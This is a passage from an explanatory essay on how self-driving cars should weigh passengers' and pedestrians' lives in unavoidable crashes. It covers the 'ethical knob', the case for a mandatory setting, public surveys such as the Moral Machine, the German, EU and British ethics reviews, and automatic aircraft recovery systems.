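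Three positions are enough only if the car knows for certain who will die. For real traffic, the scholars propose a continuous dial. The passenger selects a number $x$ between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the passenger's life, and everyone outside the car gets the weight $1-x$. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with probability $p_1$ and that driving straight on would kill a pedestrian with probability $p_2$. The car swerves if

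$$x\,p_1 < (1-x)\,p_2$$

The first two rows below use the scholars' main example and a variation of it, and the third shows the impartial setting in the same variation. The last two use their examples of extreme selfishness.

| Dial $x$ | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Weighted risks (swerve / straight) | The car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 / 0.36 | swerves |
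| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.28 | goes straight |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 / 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.095 / 0.05 | goes straight |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.0198 / 0.01 | goes straight |

The dial lets the passenger choose the weight $w$ that an engineer would otherwise set. A dial setting of $x$ gives $w = x/(1-x)$, so at 0.60 the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the wall, the car stopped swerving once $w$ passed about 1.39, which is a dial setting of 0.58. A passenger could therefore have shifted most of the danger to the pedestrian by moving the dial slightly past the middle.

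When more people are involved, the car multiplies each weighted risk by the number of people who face it. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the main example gives $0.30 \times 4 = 1.2$ for swerving and $0.36 \times 2 = 0.72$ for going straight, so the car goes straight.

In the last row of the table, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Outcomes like this are why even the designers of the dial want a limit on it. Contissa and colleagues leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and Millan-Blanquel and colleagues also criticise extreme settings for exposing pedestrians to needless risk. A law could easily set the limit as a maximum value of $w$. If no passenger could count for more than two pedestrians, for instance, a car would never kill a pedestrian for certain to spare one passenger a risk of less than 50%.

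Contissa and colleagues prefer the dial to a choice among cars with different fixed settings because a passenger could change it from trip to trip, for example when a child is on board. They also worry that manufacturers, if left to choose, would protect passengers at pedestrians' expense, because they compete for the passengers who buy or rent the cars. This is a good argument against letting the maker alone decide, but it doesn't clearly support the dial, since the same passengers would be setting it.

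### Who can plead necessity

The legal case for the dial rests on the defence of necessity. Details differ between countries, but Contissa and colleagues name two common requirements. The accused must have faced a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, and the act must have been proportionate to the danger. Contissa and colleagues apply these requirements to three crashes and compare a human driver, a programmer and a passenger who has a dial.

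| The car can hit | or swerve and kill | Human driver stays on course | Maker programs the car to stay on course | Passenger selects "egoist" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Justifiable, because the law can treat letting people die differently from killing | Doubtful | The dial has no effect, and the car minimises deaths |
| One pedestrian | The passenger | Covered by necessity | Depends on the country | Necessity may apply |
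| Several pedestrians | The passenger | Covered by necessity | Unjustifiable anywhere | Necessity may apply |

In the first crash, a driver who freezes at the wheel has not decided to kill anyone, but a programmer has compared the outcomes in advance and chosen the one with more deaths. The difference between acting and failing to act therefore disappears. In the other two crashes, the programmer has difficulty claiming necessity because the person in danger is somebody else. Some countries extend necessity to a person who harms one stranger to rescue another, but this is controversial. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who rejects programming that minimises deaths because, he argues, the law does not generally allow people to kill an innocent person to save others.

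A dial returns the choice to the passenger, whose own life is at stake. The scholars argue that the passenger anticipated the danger when selecting the setting, so the defence of necessity may apply as it would to a driver. But a court could reply that the first requirement of the defence is a present danger, and the passenger may have set the dial months earlier, in a parked car. The scholars accept that choosing in advance removes the distinction between acting and failing to act, so the timing should presumably make some difference to necessity too.

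Proportion is also a problem for the necessity defence. In later lecture slides, also called *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor explain necessity with two climbers hanging from a fraying rope that will soon break. The upper climber survives by cutting loose the lower one, who would have died a moment later anyway. The child in the tunnel would live if the car hit the wall, so a passenger who selects "egoist" needs a broader version of the defence than the upper climber does. The 2017 paper leaves open whether the defence would apply at all to the extreme settings.

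Even if it does, it only prevents punishment, and the passenger may still have to compensate the victims. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings or limit the cover.

### Letting software find the setting

Few people could say whether they want their dial at 0.55 or 0.65. In Lepird's trial with aircraft collision avoidance, an expert's comparisons implied weights far from the ones Lepird had guessed, which suggests that such numbers are hard to choose by intuition even in a technical field.

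In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) tried having the car learn the knob's value. They used a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate solutions and produces the next generation from the better ones, with some random changes. Their candidates were neural networks that set the knob. In simulation, the networks learned from collisions and searched for a trade-off between the passengers' ethical preferences and social values.

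This spares the passenger from picking a number, but whoever writes the score that decides which networks survive now chooses how much the passenger's preferences count against everyone else's interests. A passenger would find that weighting much harder to inspect than a dial.

### The case for a mandatory setting

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that a personal setting would make people less safe, including those who used it to protect themselves. They compared the choice of setting to a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory model in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, cooperating means setting the car to minimise deaths, even if its passenger dies.

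Pan (2022) gives a numerical example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their article. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either. In a dilemma, one person dies if every car follows a rule that minimises deaths, while an average of 1.5 people die if every car protects its own passengers.

If one car carries two people and another carries one, everyone in one of the cars must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides, selfish cars kill 1.5 people on average. A selfish car with one passenger kills the two people in the other car, and a selfish car with two passengers kills one. Cars that minimise deaths always kill one. A person's average chance of dying is therefore 1/2 with selfish cars and 1/3 with cars that minimise deaths.

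Gogoll and Müller call one of their travellers Johanna. On the same assumptions, she can be in four positions:

| Johanna's position | Chance | What happens to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, in the car that decides | 1/6 | She dies if her car minimises deaths and lives if it is selfish |
| Alone, in the other car | 1/6 | She dies either way |
| With a companion, in the car that decides | 1/3 | She lives either way |
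| With a companion, in the other car | 1/3 | She dies if the lone traveller's car is selfish |

Adding up the cases in which she dies gives her total risk for each combination of settings:

| Johanna's risk of death in a dilemma | The others minimise deaths | The others are selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Her car minimises deaths** | 1/3 (33%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| **Her car is selfish** | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |

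Selecting the selfish setting cuts Johanna's risk by about 17 percentage points in either column. The other two travellers have the same reason to select it. If all three do, each faces a 50% risk, although it could have been 33%.

The common rule for aircraft is easier to keep because a crew that breaks it also endangers itself, whereas Johanna would gain by breaking a common rule for cars. Gogoll and Müller concluded that only the state could maintain such a rule for cars. In a passage that Bracanović quotes, they propose an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

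### Unequal risks

The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each position. Suppose instead that Johanna always travels alone and the other two always travel together. With selfish cars, each of the three has a 50% risk of dying in a dilemma. With cars that minimise deaths, Johanna dies every time and the other two never do. The average risk still falls to 33%, but she has no selfish reason to support the mandate.

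Gogoll and Müller answer that people should judge the rule over many journeys. Someone who commutes alone may ride with family at the weekend, and anyone can be the person a car spares or the person it sacrifices. This is reasonable for many people, but not for somebody who lives alone and rarely carries passengers. They also noted that a mandate might encourage people to share cars for safety, though they thought it highly unlikely that hiring companions would matter much.

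Pedestrians fit the model less well, because they have no car settings to choose. They would gain from the mandate when a selfish car would have hit a group to save one passenger. But in the tunnel there is one life on each side, so a rule that minimises deaths does not determine whom to save. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues raise the same problem with utilitarian programming, which aims at the best total outcome. A legislature that adopted Gogoll and Müller's rule would still have to answer Millar's original question, or let the car choose at random.

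### How selfish people would be

The dilemma also depends on what people want. In surveys that Contissa and colleagues cite, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers. These findings support Gogoll and Müller's argument, though respondents did not have to act on their answers and few can have had any experience of such a car.

Johanna's setting matters only when she is alone in the car that decides, because the selfish setting then saves her and kills two others. If she values a stranger's life at more than half her own, she will prefer to minimise deaths and faces no dilemma. Millar expected some people to feel this way, such as a very old driver who would always choose the wall over a child.

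In Bracanović's account, Gogoll and Müller reply that generous people would eventually notice selfish people taking advantage of them and would switch out of self-interest. The table only partly supports this. Johanna's risk is highest, at 67%, when she is generous and the others are not. But the selfish setting lowers her risk by the same 17 percentage points whether the others are selfish or generous, so their selfishness gives her no new self-interested reason to switch. It might well make her resentful, and people who are generous only to those who are generous in return would then change their settings.

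The state could also change the incentives without fixing the setting. In their slides, Contissa and colleagues treat road safety as a public goods game. In the basic game, $N$ players put tokens into a shared pot, the organiser multiplies the pot by a factor $m$ between 1 and $N$, and everyone gets an equal share. Each token a player contributes adds $m$ tokens to the pot but returns only $m/N$ to that player, which is less than one. Each player therefore does better by keeping their tokens, although all would end up with more if everyone contributed.

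They then simulated 1,000 cars with random initial knob settings over 1,000 rounds, each with 1,000 accident scenarios, and let the cars change their settings with experience. The population quickly became egoist when the penalty for selfish choices was low, but became altruistic when it was high. In their slides, they call these results preliminary and list insurance premiums, fines and moral cost among the possible penalties. A steep premium might therefore partly replace a mandate, but it would also let rich passengers buy protection at the expense of people outside the car.

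### What a mandate would have to say

Gogoll and Müller derived their rule from what people would agree to in their own interest. The philosopher Derek Leben started from a similar idea but reached a different rule. He proposed an algorithm based on John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles without knowing which position they will occupy. The algorithm compares the worst outcome for any person under each action and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

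Contissa and colleagues apply the two rules to one crash. If the car goes straight, a pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying. If it swerves, three passers-by each have a 60% chance. Going straight kills 0.9 people on average and swerving kills 1.8, so a car that minimises deaths goes straight. A car following Leben's rule swerves, because the person worst off then faces a 60% risk instead of 90%. They find this hard to accept, because someone who did not know which of the four people they would be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car goes straight and 45% if it swerves. They think Leben's rule may be more plausible for injuries, for example when the car can either paralyse one person's legs or cause three people to lose one leg each, though they call this very debatable.

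A state that wants a single setting can't choose one by appealing to the prisoner's dilemma alone, because any setting that everyone shares would prevent the race towards selfishness. The legislature also has to decide how harm should be distributed among different people.

Bracanović argues that the state should not make this choice. A mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from the individual and uses the person it sacrifices merely as a means to save others. A vote by citizens would not make it right, just as a referendum does not settle whether capital punishment is right. Bracanović also warns people who care only about consequences that killing one healthy hospital patient to supply organs for five others would save four lives on balance but make people afraid of hospitals. Bracanović compares mandatory settings to a "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher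 John Harris in which a computer picks healthy people at random to be killed for their organs.

Gogoll and Müller can argue that their rule lowers the typical traveller's risk before anyone knows who the victim will be. But the lottery could do that too, so they need another reason to treat cars differently. One possible reason is that a person on the road has already accepted some risk from traffic, while a patient who comes in for a routine test has not agreed to be a donor. That argument is stronger for passengers than for a child beside the road.

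Contissa and colleagues raise a more practical objection. If the law requires every car to be impartial, many people may refuse to use one and go on driving themselves. The rule could then cause more deaths in ordinary traffic than it prevents in rare dilemmas. Whether it would is an empirical question that depends on how much safer the cars are and how many buyers the rule puts off.

Bracanović proposes a car with no ethics setting, meaning no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another. This would remove the dial and the mandate but leave a default, because, as Pan reports from Gogoll and Müller, a computer must have some reaction ready if nobody has given it a specific order. A car that brakes in its lane will hit the child in the tunnel. Still, a rule that never compares lives does not single anyone out to be sacrificed, which matters more to Bracanović than the few extra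 lives a comparison might save.

### A mandated default that users can adjust

Some writers looked for a position between free choice and a single rule. Nyholm suggested general limits for all cars, within which some people might choose to be more altruistic than the law expects. This would address Lin's worry about racist settings. It would also avoid the prisoner's dilemma if people could depart from the common rule only by taking more risk themselves, since nobody could then choose the setting that makes others worse off.

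Millan-Blanquel and colleagues, control engineers at the University of Sheffield, sketched a system of this kind. The user selects one of six ethical theories on the car's screen, including utilitarianism, altruism and egoism. The system ranks eight ethical concerns about harm to oneself and others in a different order for each theory. In an emergency, the car first looks for a safe manoeuvre. If there is none, it chooses the manoeuvre that satisfies the most conditions, counting both the user's preferences and the stored legal requirements. The engineers intend the law to set the bounds, but if the software only counts conditions, several personal preferences could outweigh one legal requirement. The legal requirements would therefore need to act as hard limits.

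Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, argues for a hybrid in which the law mandates the default and the user keeps limited control. The paper draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. A well-known 2003 experiment by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which asked people online whether they would be organ donors, shows how strong a default can be. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed; when they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors; and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

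If drivers behave similarly, whoever sets the default will decide what most cars do. The risk to others then depends on how many people change the default. In Gogoll and Müller's example, the average number of deaths in a dilemma would rise only from 1 to 1.05 if one traveller in ten switched from minimising deaths to the selfish setting, but to 1.5 if everyone did.

Organ donation is an imperfect guide, because people care more about some settings than others. In the cars that Cox and colleagues inspected, most lane departure systems were on but most audible speed warnings were off, which suggests that drivers do not accept every feature a car offers. Unlike a speed warning, which is annoying on every trip, an ethics setting would make no noise and would probably never affect its owner. Most people would have little reason to open the menu unless they saw a crash in the news.

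This inertia helps the hybrid as a safety measure but weakens the case that it respects the passenger's autonomy. Millar had argued that users must be informed about the moral consequences of a setting and choose it explicitly, and someone who never opens the menu has neither been informed nor made a choice. Requiring an answer before the car's first journey would come closer to meeting these conditions, but it would also remove the default, which is the state's main means of keeping most cars on the common setting.

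## What the public said and what ethics commissions made of it, 2015 to 2026

Gogoll and Müller, in arguing for a mandatory setting, assume that people would protect themselves rather than strangers if the law let them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people about this directly in six online surveys, which *Science* published in 2016. Over the next decade researchers polled millions more, and public authorities in Germany, the European Union and Britain turned to expert panels or to workshops with citizens. The answers vary considerably, partly because the questions were different.

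### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

The six samples total 1,928 people, US residents who each earned 25 cents on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

| Survey | People | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 182 | Whether it is more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same sacrifice, for 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
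| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy a car, with a relative riding along | Median 50 out of 100 if it protects its passengers, 19 if it minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | How to share 100 points among several algorithms | The car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
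| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a law | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

Most participants thought a car should sacrifice its passenger if this saved enough people, and they leaned that way even when they imagined a relative in the car. They were content for others to own such a car but less keen to own one themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a broader term for the kind of trap that Gogoll and Müller described.

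A law could remove the trap, but the last survey supports Contissa and colleagues' worry that many people would then refuse to use automated cars. Suppose these cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule that minimises deaths in dilemmas would prevent another ten a year. If the rule put buyers off and delayed the cars' adoption by three months, 250 people would die, and the rule would take 25 years to save that many. This is why Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be both necessary and counterproductive.

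The fall from 59 to 21 is weak evidence of how long such a delay would be. Participants rated their interest in a car they could not yet buy, just after imagining that it killed them, in some versions with their child beside them. A real buyer would also think about price, convenience and the everyday crashes the car avoids. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last.

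People may also act differently from how they answer a questionnaire. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had 189 people drive a car in virtual reality and choose between two lanes. When one adult stood in one lane and two in the other, only seven drivers hit the pair. In another scene, the lane without people ended in a chasm. About half the drivers went over the edge to spare even the smallest groups, and in the model that best fitted everyone's choices, drivers switched to sacrificing themselves when five or more people were in the way.

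The drivers were more generous than expected from the purchase scores, but they lost nothing by it. One of them drove into the group on purpose, reasoning that the car was too slow to kill anyone. The drivers also decided in the moment and for themselves, which a manufacturer cannot do.

### Forty million decisions

In June 2016 the same three researchers and several colleagues launched the Moral Machine, a website that presents crashes as a kind of game. In each crash, a self-driving car's brakes fail. The visitor sees two pictures, showing what happens if the car stays on course and if it swerves, and clicks on the preferable outcome. A session has 13 crashes. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

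They needed so many because the crashes varied in nine ways at once: humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, women or men, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, crossing legally or illegally, and staying on course or swerving. To separate these influences, the team used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that market researchers use to work out which features of a product matter to buyers. For age, it gives

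$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49. When one side was young and the other old, visitors therefore spared the young side about three times in four.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to favour people crossing legally, people of high status, the fit and women. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. About 493,000 visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and dividing them by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

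Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues used an algorithm to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and has a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It has a stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

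Some of these differences correlate with conditions in each country. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, perhaps because they see it every day. Respondents from countries with large gaps between rich and poor were more willing to save an executive over a homeless person. A manufacturer that adapted its cars to local opinion would therefore build local inequality into them, which is a reason to be cautious about doing so.

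The visitors chose to take part, so nobody knows how well they represent their countries. One country supplied more than 448,000 respondents and another only 101. Awad and colleagues conceded that the sample probably resembles internet users who like new technology, and told policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. They also conceded that their crash scenarios were unrealistic, since they left no uncertainty about who everyone was or who would die. A third criticism, that visitors could not say the car should ignore who people are, led to a dispute in *Nature*.

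### When people can choose to treat everyone equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, split 2,352 people from the United States and Britain into two groups. The first had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse, and 87.7% saved the women. The second group had a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% took it. Equal treatment was also the most popular answer when the people at risk differed in age, fitness or status, and even when some had broken the law. Most people wanted the car to favour one group only when the choice was between many lives and few.

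In their reply to the critics, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. The third would sound much worse, they argued, if it were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they described the third option as a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted to spare the law-abiding over law-breakers.

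After their 13 decisions, visitors to the Moral Machine could set a slider for each of the nine preferences, putting it in the middle if they thought the factor should not count. In the team's unpublished data from 585,531 people who used the sliders, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally stayed strong. For sex and fitness, the most common position was the middle. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the crashes but indicated with the slider that status should not matter. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign of a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

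Each slider's default position, however, was the one the software had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, so anyone who left it alone was counted as confirming the estimate. To address this, the team separately analysed people who had moved the slider in question and got similar results. This helps, but on at least one slider those people were only about a third of the total, and a starting position can influence even someone who moves away from it.

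Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that the third option, "treat people equally", does not tell a car which way to go when it must hit one of two people. The car could stay on course, choose at random or alternate from one crash to the next, all of which ignore who the people are. Their study offered 102 people these concrete rules instead of the vague phrase. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76% of the time, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation.

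The share who wanted the car to be blind to age changed greatly with the wording:

| Survey | The third option | Share choosing it for a child and an elderly person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both lives equally | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% |

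The last sample is small, and the surveys differ in other ways too. But a legislator could find a majority for or against letting a car favour children. The surveys don't conflict in this way on gender, where about 90% of answers were impartial even in the third survey.

### Asking about risk

Krügel and Uhl argued that researchers should survey people about risks instead of certain deaths. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022), they asked whether a car should minimise the probability of an accident or balance it against the severity.

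Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. Keeping left gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of scraping an oncoming car, and keeping right gives a 2 in 10,000 chance of knocking the cyclist down. A car programmed only to minimise accidents would keep right, but one programmed to also take into account how badly people would be hurt would probably keep left.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, used an interactive display to show traffic situations to a representative sample of Germans, who chose the car's manoeuvre. Their choices clearly differed from a strategy of simply avoiding collisions. They were also willing to accept some risk as passengers to make other road users safer, so the social dilemma may be milder when passengers face a slightly higher risk instead of certain death. This seems plausible, since drivers already accept small risks for others when they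 move over for a cyclist.

The regional differences seem to shrink as well. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found their preferences about risk "strikingly similar". In every country the vast majority rejected simply minimising the chance of an accident. The differences may be smaller partly because the Moral Machine compared 130 countries and included social status and sex, on which cultures might be expected to disagree more than on how much room to give a bicycle. Still, the questions about risk are closer to the decisions that cars actually make.

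### What Germany's commission ruled out

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reported in June 2017, before most of this evidence existed. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The other 13 members included a Catholic bishop, the heads of the national motoring club and the consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

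Under their 20 rules, engineers should first use every technical means, from better brakes to smarter roads, to keep dilemmas from arising. If harm is still unavoidable, the car must protect people from injury, even if that means damaging property or harming animals. The members knew this could go wrong, for instance if hitting a tanker lorry causes an oil spill or a crash cuts off a city's electricity. They adopted the rule anyway because it would work in most cases and engineers could already implement it.

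The Ethics Commission held that no general standard is possible for choosing between one human life and another, because too much depends on the situation and the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. It did, however, forbid cars from distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition, a ban that German and EU rules on approving vehicles later adopted. The ban directly conflicts with the preference for sparing the young that Moral Machine participants expressed. Awad and colleagues did not say that governments must follow the public here, but warned them to have an explanation ready for when a car kills a child it could have spared.

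One member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, gave an interview for the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But the ban removes some reasons for choosing a victim without settling which way to steer, the same gap that Paulo and colleagues found in "equal treatment".

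### Where the members could not agree

The Ethics Commission was divided over whether the number of people saved should matter. It started from a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this turns them into mere instruments.

The members distinguished software from that case because a programmer, unlike a pilot who fires on an airliner, works before anyone knows who the victims will be. If programming to minimise casualties lowers the risk equally for every road user, it is in everyone's interest at that stage, including those it later kills. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Under the rules, general programming to reduce the number of injuries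 therefore "may be justifiable".

If equal reduction has to hold strictly, though, hardly any real program will meet the condition. Gogoll and Müller's rule would not meet it for a traveller who always rides alone, and pedestrians, cyclists and people in heavy cars start from very different risks.

The Ethics Commission would not accept that a car may kill one person to save several, even in an emergency. If a car's brakes failed with three people in its lane, it would be forbidden to swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander. A different answer might be right if several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim left is to save as many as possible. If four people are spread across the road and the car will hit someone whatever it does, steering towards the fewest seems reasonable. The members reached no consensus on this second kind of case and recommended further study.

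Most of the drivers in Faulhaber and colleagues' experiment steered onto the pavement and hit one person to spare a larger group on the road. The German rules, by contrast, forbid those who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who do not.

That sentence seems to protect the pedestrian from the passenger. But the Ethics Commission also says in its report that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, and that self-protection does not automatically rank below protecting the innocent. The two statements favour different choices in the case of the child in Millar's tunnel. The Commission does not say whether a child who has run into the road counts as uninvolved, so a manufacturer could not tell from the rules whether its car should hit the wall.

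### The European group's answer

In 2020 the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, with 20 recommendations from a group of 14 independent experts. Bonnefon, who had helped run both the social dilemma surveys and the Moral Machine, chaired the group. The group did not propose programming cars to follow the Moral Machine's results.

The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, so it looked instead at how the car distributes risk whenever it is driving. In its view, if the car consistently distributes risk in a way that makes roads safer and protects different kinds of road users more equally, what it does in a crash can count as ethical, even though nobody programmed a choice of victim. The group also wanted cars to compensate for some road users' greater vulnerability, for example by driving more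 cautiously around pedestrians and cyclists.

This avoids the question the German commission could not resolve, but somebody still has to decide how much extra protection a cyclist deserves and how much delay or danger a passenger should accept in return. A cost function needs numbers for both, and the recommendations do not provide them.

### What 84 people in Britain thought of a careful driver

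Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the government must write a statement of principles explaining how it will judge this. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops held in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk to find out how people understood the phrase. Drivers and non-drivers were in separate groups. The 84 participants saw accident statistics, questioned an expert and discussed scenarios before giving their views.

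Before the workshops, 37.9% of participants thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles and 44.8% were unsure. Afterwards, 72.6% thought it reasonable. Some of the increase came from clearing up a misunderstanding rather than from careful reflection. At first many people took the phrase to mean an average driver, which most considered too low a standard. The organisers then showed them a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average, and support grew once they understood this. The final figure therefore shows approval for a demanding reading of the law, and the public may feel misled if the government later applies a looser one.

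Even then, participants disagreed about how high the standard was. One thought half of all drivers would meet it, while others in the same group wanted about the best 5%. Non-drivers in Leicester did not think most drivers were careful and competent. When shown a crash, participants usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it, so few people may believe an engineer who says after a death that the harm was unavoidable.

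The participants agreed most firmly that the government should set the standard. Nobody suggested leaving it to the companies, which the participants did not want to "mark their own homework". Asked what evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety results.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), the web page that accompanied the report's release in June, says the findings will inform the statement of principles. The report acknowledges that its 84 participants were not a representative sample. An earlier exercise was larger, with more than 150 people attending three workshops each in late 2018, according to Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*.

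### Whose answer should count

Awad and colleagues give a practical reason for asking the public. If ethicists agreed on a rule that citizens found repellent, people would refuse to use the cars, and the agreement would be useless. A survey is therefore a good way to predict outrage, but it doesn't show that the majority is right, and the researchers themselves say that public preferences need not be the main basis of policy.

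Critics doubt that the raw answers deserve even that much weight. Noah Goodall, the transport researcher who devised the motorcycle helmet case, told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that people suggest unethical actions "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars. The slider data on social status support their argument, because visitors, on reflection, rejected a preference that their own clicks had shown. A survey that lets people reconsider their answers deserves more weight than one that only collects reactions.

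An appointed commission can give reasons that anyone can check. The Ethics Commission could also appeal to something stronger than its members' opinions, because Germany's constitution protects human dignity regardless of public opinion. That argument works well for the ban on choosing victims by age or gender. It works less well for whether to save the greater number, since the commission's 14 members all accepted the constitution and still disagreed. The public is unusually consistent on that question. People wanted to save more lives in the surveys, in virtual reality, on the sliders and when they could choose equal treatment instead. A parliament settling the matter would have reason to give that preference some weight, while asking whether people would say the same about a bystander on the pavement.

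No voter chose the commission's members, and its rules had no legal force by themselves. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them, and elected politicians can be held to account for that decision. The presence of Daimler and Volkswagen is harder to defend to the people who came to the British workshops. Many of them objected, often without prompting, to companies that stand to profit having any role in setting the standard. In the commission's favour, carmakers know what their software can do, and two of the 14 members were their executives. But those two helped write rules for their own companies' products, on a question where the British participants did not trust even the information companies gave.

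## Automatic functions that overrule or replace the pilot, 2014 to 2026

Envelope protection limits what a pilot can command, and TCAS gives advice that the pilot still has to carry out. Other functions take the controls without a request from the pilot. One has saved a dozen F-16 pilots since 2014. Another, MCAS, entered service about three years after the first. It repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed all 346 people on board.

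### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began using on F-16s in 2014.

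The software takes the aircraft's position from GPS, looks up the terrain in a stored map and projects the flight path forward. It waits until an awake and aware pilot would already have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018). Then it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

The last moment can come surprisingly high. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes the rescue of a student pilot whose F-16 began its automatic recovery at 8,760 ft and 652 knots. If an aircraft dives at an angle $\gamma$ and pulls out at a constant speed $v$ and load factor $n$, it loses a height of

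$$\Delta h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

At 652 knots, a 5 g recovery from a 45° dive takes about 2,700 ft of altitude. Each second spent rolling upright first would add nearly 800 ft.

The system could pull up earlier and leave more room, but its designers wanted it first to do no harm, then not to get in the pilot's way, and only then to avoid the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that frequent needless pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, or lead them to switch the system off and lose its protection. The software does nothing unless it is clear both that there is a danger and that intervening would make things safer. The designers of ACAS X made a similar trade-off by penalising needless alerts rather than by ranking goals.

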